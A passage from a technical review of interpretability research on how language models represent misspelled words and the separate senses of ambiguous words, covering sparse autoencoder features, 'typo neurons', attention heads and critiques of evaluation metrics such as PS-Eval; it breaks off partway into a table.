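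Changing the size of the autoencoder or the number of active features reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. Another idea is to train a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. One such "meta-autoencoder" broke a feature for "Einstein" into parts that include "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". This method doesn't fill the original gaps, but it could show which general features a specific one has absorbed. Chanin and colleagues also suggest penalties that account for the hierarchy between features.

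Matryoshka autoencoders, a later design, are trained with nested sets of features, and the smallest set has to reconstruct the vector without the rest. If the "S" feature is in the smallest set and the "short" feature is not, leaving the "S" feature inactive on " short" worsens that set's reconstruction. This removes much of the training pressure toward absorption between sets, though two features in the same set can still merge.

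It is unclear whether this design also changes the number of single-token features. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues classified 0.99% of a Matryoshka autoencoder's features as single-token, compared with 0.95% for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. But their method can select at most about 1% of features, so it would hide any larger difference.

### Matching a misspelled word to the correct one

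A typing mistake usually leaves the model without a token for the whole word. The model then has to combine the fragments, as it does for any split word, but the fragments no longer spell the word correctly. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with words that Llama-2-7B stores as one token. They swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted one or added one, and gave the model the result in its usual context:

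| Mistake | Tokens for "development" |
|---|---|
| Letters swapped | "de", "vel", "p", "oment" |
| Letter deleted | "de", "vel", "oment" |
| Letter added | "dev", "elf", "op", "ment" |

The last example shows how misleading the fragments can be, since an extra "f" has produced "elf".

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for a match with the embedding of the correctly spelled word, as they had for split words with no misspelling. At the best layer, about 40% of misspelled words matched, half the rate for correctly spelled ones. In total, 66% of misspelled words matched in at least one layer, compared with 93.2% of correctly spelled ones. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B did better than Llama-2-7B on misspelled words.

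Success rates for both kinds of word peaked at about the same depth, which suggests that the model uses the same process for both and that misspellings make it less reliable. A vector that fails to match may still carry the word's meaning. It could represent "development" together with the fact that it was misspelled, which might put it closer to some other embedding. Context seems to have helped only a little, because success rates were just slightly lower without it.

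### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, searched for the neurons and attention heads that deal with misspellings. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"). For each model, they kept the 5,000 definitions on which it was most confident of the right answer (1,000 for the Llama models), so accuracy on the original, correctly spelled definitions is 100% by design.

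They made three versions of each definition:

| Version | Text | Tokens for "young" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | "a young swan" | "young" |
| Typo | "a youneg swan" | "you", "neg" |
| Split | "a young swan" | "y", "oung" |

The typo version inserts a random letter or digit into the word that mattered most to the answer. The split version keeps the correct spelling but has as many tokens as the typo version. Without the split version, a neuron that responds to any split word would look like one that responds to typos.

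For each neuron $n$, they averaged the activation over the tokens of the chosen word and the position just before the answer. The neuron's score is

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right),$$

where each $s_n$ is the average activation on one version of the text. Suppose a neuron averages 0.2 on clean text, 0.9 on split text and 1.0 on text with typos. Its score is only 0.1, because splitting alone explains most of its response. If it averages 0.3 on split text instead, its score is 0.7. Tsuji and colleagues call the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons.

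The distribution of these neurons across layers varies by model. Gemma 2 has many in the first fifth of its layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the last fifth. All the models also have many in between. In Gemma 2, the share in the late layers grew when the input had 16 typos instead of one.

Tsuji and colleagues interpret these locations using the stages of processing that Lad and colleagues proposed. On this view, early typo neurons correct a word while the model combines its fragments, middle ones use the wider context, and late ones refine the result before the model outputs the next token. But Tsuji and colleagues infer the neurons' roles from their depth. They did not vary the amount of context to see which neurons depend on it.

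The score may also select neurons for other reasons. The inserted character is sometimes a digit, as in "s5wan", so a neuron that responds to digits would score highly without detecting misspellings. The score also isn't adjusted for how strongly a neuron usually activates, so if activations are larger in some layers, more of the top 0.5% will come from those layers.

### Removing the typo neurons

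If these neurons only corrected typos, removing them should reduce accuracy on misspelled text and leave clean text unaffected. Tsuji and colleagues identified the neurons from 100 definitions, set their outputs to zero and tested the models on the rest. For comparison, they removed the same number of random neurons. The table shows accuracy, which was 1.00 on clean text before any removal:

| Model | Clean, random removed | Clean, typo neurons removed | Typos, none removed | Typos, random removed | Typos, typo neurons removed |
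|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
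| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

In Gemma 2 2B, removing the typo neurons lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.73 on misspelled text and from 1.00 to 0.84 on clean text. On both kinds of text, accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than after removing random neurons. The neurons matter for the task, but this result is not evidence that they matter more when a word is misspelled.

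The same is true of most of the other models. The additional loss was clearly larger on misspelled text only in the 3B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 2.5, by about five points in each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the additional loss was three points larger on clean text.

The name "typo neuron" therefore describes what makes these neurons more active, not their function. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the neurons also process general grammar or word structure. They might also help produce the answer, because the score includes the position just before the answer. A neuron that is more active there when the model's prediction is uncertain could count as a typo neuron without responding to the misspelled word.

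In the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, more of the typo neurons were in early layers when a typo led to a wrong answer than when the model still answered correctly. In all three sizes, more were between 20% and 40% of the way through the network when the model answered correctly despite the typo. The neurons at that depth are the best candidates for correcting typos, though this is only a correlation. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate neurons that correct typos from neurons whose activity the typos disrupt.

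### Attention heads and typos

Tsuji and colleagues looked for "typo heads" by measuring how far each attention head's weights were from being spread evenly over the earlier tokens. They scored the heads with the same formula they had used for neurons. A positive score should mean that a head concentrates more on particular tokens when there is a typo, and a negative score that it spreads its attention more widely. The strongest scores were almost all negative, so they conclude that heads correct typos by using the wider context.

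But the formula controls for splitting only when the score is positive. Suppose a head's concentration is 0.50 on clean text and 0.40 on both split text and text with typos. The head responds only to splitting, yet its score is $0.40 - 0.50 = -0.10$, which would make it a strong typo head. A negative score would show that typos themselves widen a head's attention only if the formula subtracted the smaller of the clean-text and split-text values.

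The ablations don't support a special role for these heads either. Tsuji and colleagues removed the 1.5% of heads with the strongest scores. In Gemma 2 27B, this lowered accuracy on misspelled text from 0.95 to 0.67, but removing random heads lowered it to 0.33. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy was 0.41 after removing typo heads and 0.88 after removing random ones. In the Llama models, both kinds of removal left accuracy below 0.2. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the results may depend heavily on which random heads they picked.

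Most of the typo heads examined in Gemma 2 9B attend strongly to the token that marks the start of the text. Gurnee and colleagues found that a typical head in GPT-2 Medium adds very little to the residual stream when it attends to that token, so it is effectively off. Slightly wider attention could therefore mean that a head is a little more active than usual, whatever its function. One head in layer 5 looks more relevant because it links words with related meanings. In the definition "not refined or pbrocessed", it could have used "refined" to help identify the misspelled word.

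A better comparison would separate the effect of a typo from the effect of getting the answer wrong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) is designed to do this for Korean, where typos consistently lower accuracy. It compares vectors from misspelled questions with those from correctly spelled questions that the model already answers incorrectly. If the two groups look alike, typos make the model fail in the usual way. If they differ, the model's activations contain a separate sign of the misspelling, which a program could use to decide when to correct the text. The study selects the layer where clean and misspelled questions are furthest apart, so it would need new questions to measure the true size of the difference.

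## Features for the separate senses of an ambiguous word

An ambiguous word reaches the model as the same token whichever meaning it has, unlike a misspelled word, which keeps its meaning but changes its tokens. The single-token features that Cho and colleagues counted respond to a word whatever it means, so they can't separate "left" in "he left" from "left" in "the left hand". That requires features that respond to a word in only one of its senses. Researchers first looked for such features in word vectors that don't depend on context.

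### Word vectors as sums of senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe. These methods give each word a single vector, based on the words that occur near it. "Tie" has one vector, although it can mean an item of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Arora and colleagues argue that this vector is close to a weighted sum:

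$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie}_3} + \cdots$$

$v_{\text{tie}_1}$ is the vector that the clothing sense would have if someone had labelled every "tie" in the text by sense and trained a separate vector for each sense. Under the paper's model of how text is produced, each weight is the sense's share of the word's occurrences, because a word's vector is roughly the average of its contexts after a linear transformation that is the same for every word. If 70% of the contexts of "left" are about departing and 30% are about a side of the body, the overall average is 0.7 times the average for departing plus 0.3 times the average for the side.

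They tested this by merging random pairs of words into artificial words, so that they knew the vectors of both "senses" in advance. With up to 1,000 merged pairs, the GloVe vectors trained for the artificial words had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77. For real ambiguous words, they built a vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and example sentences. The word's own vector had a similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest combination of its sense vectors. The closest combination of three random vectors in the same 300-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.1.

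As with a sparse autoencoder, many combinations give the same total, so Arora and colleagues narrowed the choice by building all the words from one shared set of directions $A_j$. They minimized

$$\sum_w \Big\lVert v_w - \sum_{j} \alpha_{w,j} A_j \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

using about 2,000 directions and at most five per word. This method is called sparse coding. It is the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, except that it solves for the best weights directly instead of training an encoder to estimate them. A direction for clothing now has to help build "trousers" and "waistcoat" as well as "tie". The table lists the words nearest to each direction for two ambiguous words:

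| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

The opera direction for "tie" is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last one or two directions for a word are often mistakes. The others are closer to topics than to dictionary senses. For example, two of the directions for "tie" concern sport, and the season sense of "spring" is spread over three. Allowing more than five directions per word mostly added noise. The theory would predict this for rare senses, since a sense that accounts for 2% of a word's occurrences contributes only 2% of the sum.

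They also gave their program a word and 20 candidate senses, each described by eight related words. The program chose four senses, of which 65% were correct on average, and it found 75% of the word's true senses. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers did about as well.

A language model uses the same embedding for every sense of " left", so that embedding may also be a sum of vectors for the separate senses, although Arora and colleagues' theory covers a different kind of training. If so, features for departing and for the side of the body could both be active on every " left" before layer 0. The model's layers would then have to use context to strengthen one and weaken the other.

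### A feature for "left" in BERT

Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to the vectors inside BERT, a 12-layer model. They trained one dictionary on the vectors from all layers, so each feature has the same direction at every layer and one can follow it through the model. They also gave rare words extra weight in training, which should keep common words from taking up most of the features.

They traced feature 30 by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly in three layers:

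| Layer | Passages with the strongest activations |
|---|---|
| 0 | "where he left his family", "by the left hand", "left halfback" |
| 2 | "by the time he left america", "what was left of this tropical depression" |
| 4 | "all boycott's employees left", "as it left the body" |

The feature's strongest examples mix the senses of "left" in layer 0. In layer 2 they mostly involve leaving, though they also include the nickname "Lefty". Yun and colleagues report that in layer 4 all of the 1,000 strongest examples use "left" to mean leaving. Layer 0 appears to be the input embedding, so "layer 4" means after four layers have run (after layer 3, counting from 0).

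To check this on ordinary occurrences as well, they used the Brown corpus, in which people have marked every word's part of speech. In layer 0, feature 30 was equally active on "left" as a verb and on other uses. In layer 2 it was more active on the verb, and in layer 4 the two groups barely overlapped. A simple classifier that received only the activation of feature 30 in layer 4 identified the verb slightly better than two programs built to label parts of speech:

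| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 30 alone | 97.2% | 95.8% | 96.5% |
| BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech | 97.5% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Average perceptron tagger | 92.7% | 95.5% | 94.1% |

The comparison favours the feature because its classifier had to learn a threshold for only one word, while the other programs label every word. Still, a single number contains nearly all the information needed for this decision.

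Separating the verb "left" from its other uses tests grammar rather than meaning. The verb can mean departed, abandoned, bequeathed or remaining, and the other uses include both left hands and the political left. A feature for "left" as a verb would therefore score as well as a feature for departing. The strongest examples in layer 4 suggest a feature for departing, but strong examples often make a feature look more specific than it is. A stricter test would compare "left America" with "left her a fortune", since "left" is a verb in both.

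The same doubt applies to Yun and colleagues' other examples. They found features for "mind" as a noun, "park" as a name and "light" as a noun, but grammar alone could separate most of these uses. They define "light" as what makes things visible, but one of the strongest examples for that feature is "a light-brown Volkswagen Beetle", where the word describes a colour.

BERT can also use the words after "left", which GPT-2 can't. The preceding word might be enough for this distinction, because "the left" and "had left" indicate the part of speech. For most nouns with two meanings, the preceding word is much less informative.

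### Comparing a word in two sentences

Minegishi and colleagues built PS-Eval to test sparse autoencoders by comparing the same word in two sentences. It uses 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half. Every word is a single token in GPT-2. For example, "space" has different meanings in a sentence about astronauts and in "The space between his teeth", but it is a noun in both, so its part of speech doesn't distinguish the two meanings.

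When GPT-2 processes "space" in "The space between his teeth", it cannot use the words that follow. Minegishi and colleagues therefore add "The space means" after the sentence and read the features at the second "space", when the model has processed the whole sentence. A good result shows that the model can represent a word's meaning at a later mention, but not that it had identified the meaning at the first one. The prompt is also unusual text, and the features at the second "space" could partly reflect the definition that the prompt leads the model to predict.

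For each sentence, they find the feature with the highest activation at the second mention. Ideally, two sentences with the same meaning share this top feature and two with different meanings don't. Suppose an autoencoder gives these results on 200 pairs:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | 80 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) |
| Different top feature | 20 (false negatives) | 50 (true negatives) |

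The scores are then:

- Accuracy, the share of pairs with the desired result, is $(80+50)/200 = 0.65$.
- Recall, the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, is $80/100 = 0.80$.
- Precision, the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning, is $80/130 \approx 0.62$.
- F1 is $2 \times 80/(2 \times 80 + 50 + 20) \approx 0.70$.
- Specificity, the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features, is $50/100 = 0.50$.

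Specificity has its usual statistical meaning here, not the one that Bricken and colleagues give it.

An autoencoder that picks features at random does best on specificity, the score that seems to matter most for separating senses. With 24,576 features, two random picks almost never agree, so nearly every pair gets different features, whether or not the meanings differ. Minegishi and colleagues include this case as a warning. They put the chance of agreement at about 3 in a billion, but for two independent picks it is 1 in 24,576, which doesn't change the conclusion.

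F1 has the opposite weakness. An autoencoder whose top feature for a word never changes has perfect recall and separates no senses at all, yet its F1 is 0.67:

| Autoencoder | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Random top feature | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top feature never changes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

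Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity here because the test has the same number of each kind of pair. Both useless autoencoders have an accuracy of 0.50, so accuracy is the safest single score.

### How well autoencoders separate senses

By this standard, the public autoencoders did poorly. Minegishi and colleagues tested one from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, one from layer 4 of Pythia-70M and one from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B:

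| Model | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

In GPT-2, the top feature stayed the same in 62% of pairs with different meanings. In Gemma, it stayed the same in 74% of pairs with the same meaning and 70% of pairs with different meanings, so the top feature contained almost no information about the word's sense. With 1,112 pairs, accuracies of 0.51 and 0.52 are within the range expected by chance.

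They also trained their own autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and varied the number of features:

| Features | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 12,288 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 24,576 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 49,152 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 98,304 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Larger autoencoders separated senses better, but the improvement levelled off. Minegishi and colleagues say this happened at about 49,000 features, based on layer 4. The differences in accuracy among the three largest sizes in that layer are smaller than the sampling error of about 0.014, and in layer 6 accuracy was still rising slightly with size.

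In their comparison of activation functions, ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and TopK. Precision and recall determine the other scores, which makes it possible to calculate specificity and accuracy for layer 4 from the published figures:

| Activation function | Active features | Recall | F1 | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
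| JumpReLU | 729 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| TopK | 383 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

JumpReLU ranks above TopK only because F1 is higher when the top feature never changes, and TopK is far more accurate. ReLU's lead is also uncertain, because an autoencoder that seems to have the same settings has an accuracy of 0.66 instead of 0.72 in the size comparison. TopK autoencoders with 192 or 96 active features did little better than chance.

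None of these autoencoders is very sparse, since they use hundreds of features to rebuild a vector of 768 numbers. Bloom's public autoencoders for the first layers of GPT-2 use about 12 to 15. Minegishi and colleagues also trained theirs on text from Word-in-Context, the source of the test sentences. When they used general web text instead, recall was higher and precision lower. The ranking may therefore not hold for the autoencoders people normally use.

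The results for depth and for attention both rely on specificity. Specificity increased from about the sixth layer onward, which Minegishi and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-2 separates senses in deeper layers, although other methods give different depths. Autoencoders also reconstruct deeper layers less accurately, which could make the top feature less consistent and so raise specificity without separating any senses.

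In the fourth layer, an autoencoder trained on the output of the attention heads had much higher specificity than autoencoders trained on the residual stream or the MLP output, but a lower F1. The paper concludes that attention helps to distinguish meanings, which is plausible because only attention can bring in the context. But the attention output also lacks the word's own embedding, which tends to keep the top feature the same. Without it, the top feature should vary more with the surrounding words, even between two sentences that use the word in the same sense. This could also explain the higher specificity, and it fits the lower F1.

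### What the top feature leaves out

PS-Eval uses only the strongest of the features that are active on a token. Suppose three features are active on "space":

| Feature | After the astronaut sentence | After the sentence about teeth |
|---|---|---|
| The token " space" | 10 | 10 |
| Outer space | 4 | 0 |
| A gap | 0 | 3 |

PS-Eval counts a pair of contexts as a failure if the ambiguous word has the same top feature in both, even when the autoencoder has separated the senses perfectly. Single-token features could make such cases common. The low specificity of the public autoencoders may therefore show only that the strongest feature identifies the word.

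The reverse mistake is also possible, because two top features can differ for reasons unrelated to meaning. Minegishi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the decoder vectors of some top features to see what they represent. The highest-scoring tokens for "space" fit its two senses. They include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for the astronaut sentence, and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for the other.

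The features for "ball" are less convincing. In the sentence about a dance, the highest-scoring tokens are "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon", so the feature seems to represent how the word might continue rather than the dance sense. For "save", the researchers interpret one feature as the sense of saving data, partly because "Cache" scores highly, but the sentence is about keeping family photographs in a drawer.

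They acknowledge that the top feature can reflect something other than the word's meaning, and suggest comparing all the features instead. When they did this in one experiment, the autoencoder's features for pairs with different meanings were further apart in cosine distance than GPT-2's original vectors. But sparse vectors that share few features are far apart whatever the reason, so the experiment would also need same-meaning pairs to show that the distance grows specifically when the meaning changes.

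### Comparing whole distributions of activations

A score that Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose takes every feature into account and uses how strongly it activates. They used it for categories such as nouns and verbs, but one could apply it to the senses of a word. For one feature and $k$ senses, let $p_i$ be the distribution of its activations on sense $i$ and $M$ the average of these distributions. With $H$ for entropy, measured in bits, the score is

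$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the feature responds to all the senses in the same way and 1 if the sense can always be determined from the feature's activation. A feature whose activation is always 3 for one sense and 6 for the other has $D = 1$, even if another feature is more active for both senses. If a feature is active on half the occurrences of one sense, always at the same strength, and never on the other sense, the entropies of the two distributions are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The entropy of the average distribution is 0.81, so $D = \sqrt{0.81 - 0.5} \approx 0.56$.

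For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the average score was 0.34 for the model's own coordinates, 0.54 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any feature whose activations all fall in one category. A feature that responds only to " table" as a noun would score 1, although it may contain no general information about nouns. A larger autoencoder probably has more such features, so the higher averages don't show that autoencoders represent grammar better.

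This problem would affect tests of word senses too. A feature that happened to be active on only one test sentence would get a perfect score for separating the senses. A fair test would need many sentences per sense and a minimum number of activations per feature.

### Features that respond to every sense

Another approach is to count the features that don't distinguish senses. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) took 407 nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had labelled each word's sense. For each word, they chose two clearly different senses and about ten sentences per sense. They first compared MLP activations between sentences. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the activations were more alike for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

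They then looked at autoencoders for GPT-2. They call a feature sense-blind if it is active on both senses and the difference between its average activations is less than half a standard deviation. The table shows the results for two sizes of autoencoder:

| Layer | Active features per word (32,000) | Sense-blind (32,000) | Sense-blind (128,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.6 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 27.8 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
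| 5 | 21.3 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 18.6 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 18.4 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

Having four times as many features made almost no difference. This contrasts with PS-Eval, where larger autoencoders did better up to a point, but the autoencoder sizes overlap little and the tests measure different things.

The percentages are rough because each sense had only ten sentences. With so few, a feature with no real preference would still show a difference of more than half a standard deviation over a quarter of the time, so the true share could be higher. The remaining features may not represent senses either, because they may respond to topics or grammar that differ between the two sets of sentences.

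Ait Hou and Hwa also read each word at its normal position in the sentence, before GPT-2 reaches any later clues. Some features may therefore seem not to distinguish senses because the model has too little information, rather than because the autoencoder has merged two senses. Running the same sentences in the PS-Eval format would help separate these explanations.

The main example given of a sense-blind feature doesn't support the interpretation that such features represent a word's form. Feature 5132 of a layer 8 autoencoder is sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that responds to so many words can't identify any of them, so it probably represents something unrelated to both form and sense.

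At the other extreme, fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons in each layer of GPT-2 had activations that differed by more than two standard deviations between the senses. To test whether such neurons matter, Ait Hou and Hwa removed the ones selective for a particular sense and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well:

| Neurons removed | Change on sense A | Change on sense B |
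|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The effect on sense B is large and specific. The evidence for sense A is weaker because removing random neurons caused a change of similar size in the other direction.

Neurons that don't individually distinguish a word's senses may still do so together. On a separate set of 20 ambiguous words, a classifier identified the sense 89.8% of the time using the most selective quarter of GPT-2's neurons, 88.3% using all neurons, and 83.6% using only neurons that were individually insensitive to sense. Some of the 83.6% may come from guessing the more common sense, but the rest suggests that information about senses is spread over many neurons, so searching for one neuron or feature per sense would miss part of it.

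### Splitting senses during training

Autoencoders can also be trained to favor separate features. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains a small meta-autoencoder, like the one that broke up the "Einstein" feature, together with the main autoencoder. Training penalizes the main autoencoder for every decoder vector that the meta-autoencoder can rebuild easily, so the main autoencoder learns directions that are harder to assemble from a few shared parts. This should discourage features that blend several concepts.

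In GPT-2 Large, an ordinary autoencoder had one feature for "too". An autoencoder trained with the penalty had two, one for "too" meaning excessively, as in "too hot", and one for "too" meaning also, as in "me too". The number of features for "let" rose from one to three, which responded to suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission. In Gemma-2-9B, the features learned with the penalty separated the senses of "cookies" and "flash".

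Levinson reports how strongly each new feature's activity correlates with that of the old one, so we can check how clean the splits are. If several rare features are never active together, the squares of their correlations with any other feature add up to at most about 1. For "let", the correlations are 0.69, 0.49 and 0.44, and their squares add up to 0.90, which is compatible with a clean split. For "too", the correlations are 0.71 and 0.80, and their squares add up to 1.14, so the two features must sometimes be active on the same "too".

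The new features weren't always easier to describe. Levinson scored the features' labels with a version of fuzzing that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance. The old feature for "too" scored 0.73, while the new ones scored 0.68 for the sense "excessively" and 0.17 for the sense "also". Across all features, the average rose from 0.230 to 0.248. Some splits could also be due to chance, since ordinary autoencoders trained from different starting values divide some activations differently too.

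These examples come from the middle of the network, before layer 20 of 36 in GPT-2 Large and at layer 23 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Training the same pair of autoencoders on the first few layers would show whether the penalty can separate senses there too or the model has not yet incorporated enough context.

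## Where and how context settles the sense of a word

In "marinated lamb" the word "lamb" means meat, and in "friendly lamb" it means an animal. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used pairs like this one to look for the attention heads that help a model tell the senses apart. The embedding for " lamb" is the same in both phrases, so an attention head has to bring the difference to the noun. If a head at "lamb" puts a weight of $a$ on the word before it, and one ignores everything else the head copies, the vector at the noun becomes

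$$x_{\text{lamb}} + a\,W_{OV}\,x_{\text{cue}}.$$

Subtracting the vector for "friendly lamb" from the vector for "marinated lamb" gives $a\,W_{OV}(x_{\text{marinated}} - x_{\text{friendly}})$. The noun's term cancels, so at this stage the difference would be the same for "pork", which isn't ambiguous. A later step has to combine the noun with the cue to select a sense of "lamb". An MLP neuron can do this by responding only when both are present, much as some neurons respond to the combined pieces of a split word.

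### Attention heads that link a noun to its cue

Rivière and Trott used 504 pairs of short English sentences, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Each noun occurs in four sentences, two per sense, and the word that indicates the sense always comes directly before it. People had rated how related the noun's two uses in each pair are, on a scale from 1 to 5. For every layer of nine Pythia models, Rivière and Trott calculated the cosine distance between the noun's two vectors. They measured how much of the variation in the ratings these distances account for ($R^2$).

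In each model's best layer, $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 for the smallest model (14 million parameters) to 0.598 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Agreement among people corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.64. The gains shrank as models grew. Pythia-410M reached 0.524, 92% of the value for the 12-billion-parameter model.

The cues themselves may account for much of these figures. "Marinated" resembles "roasted" more than "friendly", so a model that only copied the cue to the noun would get a positive $R^2$ without selecting any sense. Calculating $R^2$ from the cue words alone would show how much the noun adds.

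Each Pythia model has checkpoints from many points in training, so we can see when the ability appears. $R^2$ rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000. Pythia-14M was close to its final value by step 2,000, while the larger models kept improving.

Rivière and Trott then looked for heads whose attention from the noun to the cue rose as $R^2$ rose. They count layers and heads from 1, so their head (3,2) is the second head in the third layer (layer 2, counting from 0). In the six-layer Pythia-14M, this head puts an average of 76% of its attention on the cue by the end of training. Attention from head (3,1) also rose with $R^2$. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, most of the candidate heads are in layers 1 to 4, and some are in the last three.

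The location depends partly on chance. In nine more training runs of Pythia-14M with different random starting weights, the improvement came at about the same steps. But the head with the strongest attention to the cue was in the third layer in about half the runs and in the fourth in the others.

### Moved and changed cues

Because the cue is always the previous word, a head that attends to the previous token in any text would look like a disambiguation head. Rivière and Trott used three tests to tell the two apart:

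| Test | Example | Pythia-14M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare attention to the cue with attention to previous tokens in general | "marinated lamb" | Higher for the cue in (3,1) and (3,2), but only in (3,2) at the end of training | Higher for the cue in 11 heads |
| Put words between cue and noun | "friendly sort of lamb" | (3,1) still attends to the cue, (3,2) mostly to "of" | Several heads still attend to the cue |
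| Use a verb or another noun as the cue | "He swung the bat", "The pond was drained" | Different heads for verbs and nouns, mostly in the last layer | Some heads attend to both |

Head (3,2) is therefore mostly a previous-token head. It can still help with ambiguous nouns, since English usually puts a modifier directly before its noun, but its attention doesn't depend on whether the previous word is a useful cue.

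Some heads in Pythia-410M are better candidates. Rivière and Trott combined the test results into one score per head, and three of the six highest-scoring heads are in the first layer. That layer receives only the token embeddings, so these heads must pick out "friendly" from "friendly sort of" by the words themselves and their distance from the noun.

It is unclear whether any of these heads respond to ambiguity. They might attend to the modifier of any noun, which Rivière and Trott suggest testing by comparing "marinated lamb" with "marinated pork". One of their results already points towards this more general function. Around the same training steps, Pythia-14M also learned to prefer normal word order, such as "wooden beam" over "beam wooden", and this preference predicted $R^2$ better than the amount of training did.

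### Removing the heads

To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott zeroed the matrices that control their attention. Such a head still copies information, but it no longer chooses what to copy according to the words. In Pythia-14M, zeroing heads (3,1) and (3,2) lowered $R^2$ by about 0.03 more than zeroing other heads in the same layer, which is about 21% of the intact model's 0.15. Resetting the matrices to their values from the first training step instead reduced $R^2$ by 33%.

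In Pythia-410M, the same treatment of the six highest-scoring heads had an effect of only about 0.001, averaged over layers. The effect was largest in the first half of the model and absent in the last layer, where $R^2$ is highest. Rivière and Trott suggest that the functions of the model's 384 heads overlap, so other heads can supply the missing information. These heads may also matter less than one would expect from their attention. The only large effects were in a model whose vectors barely match human judgments.

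### Distances between senses in different layers

Other researchers have followed the distance between two senses through the whole network. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and words that have gained a new meaning, such as "mouse". They measured the cosine distance between the word's vectors in two sentences. For words with unrelated meanings, the distance was largest in the middle layers of all three models:

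| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
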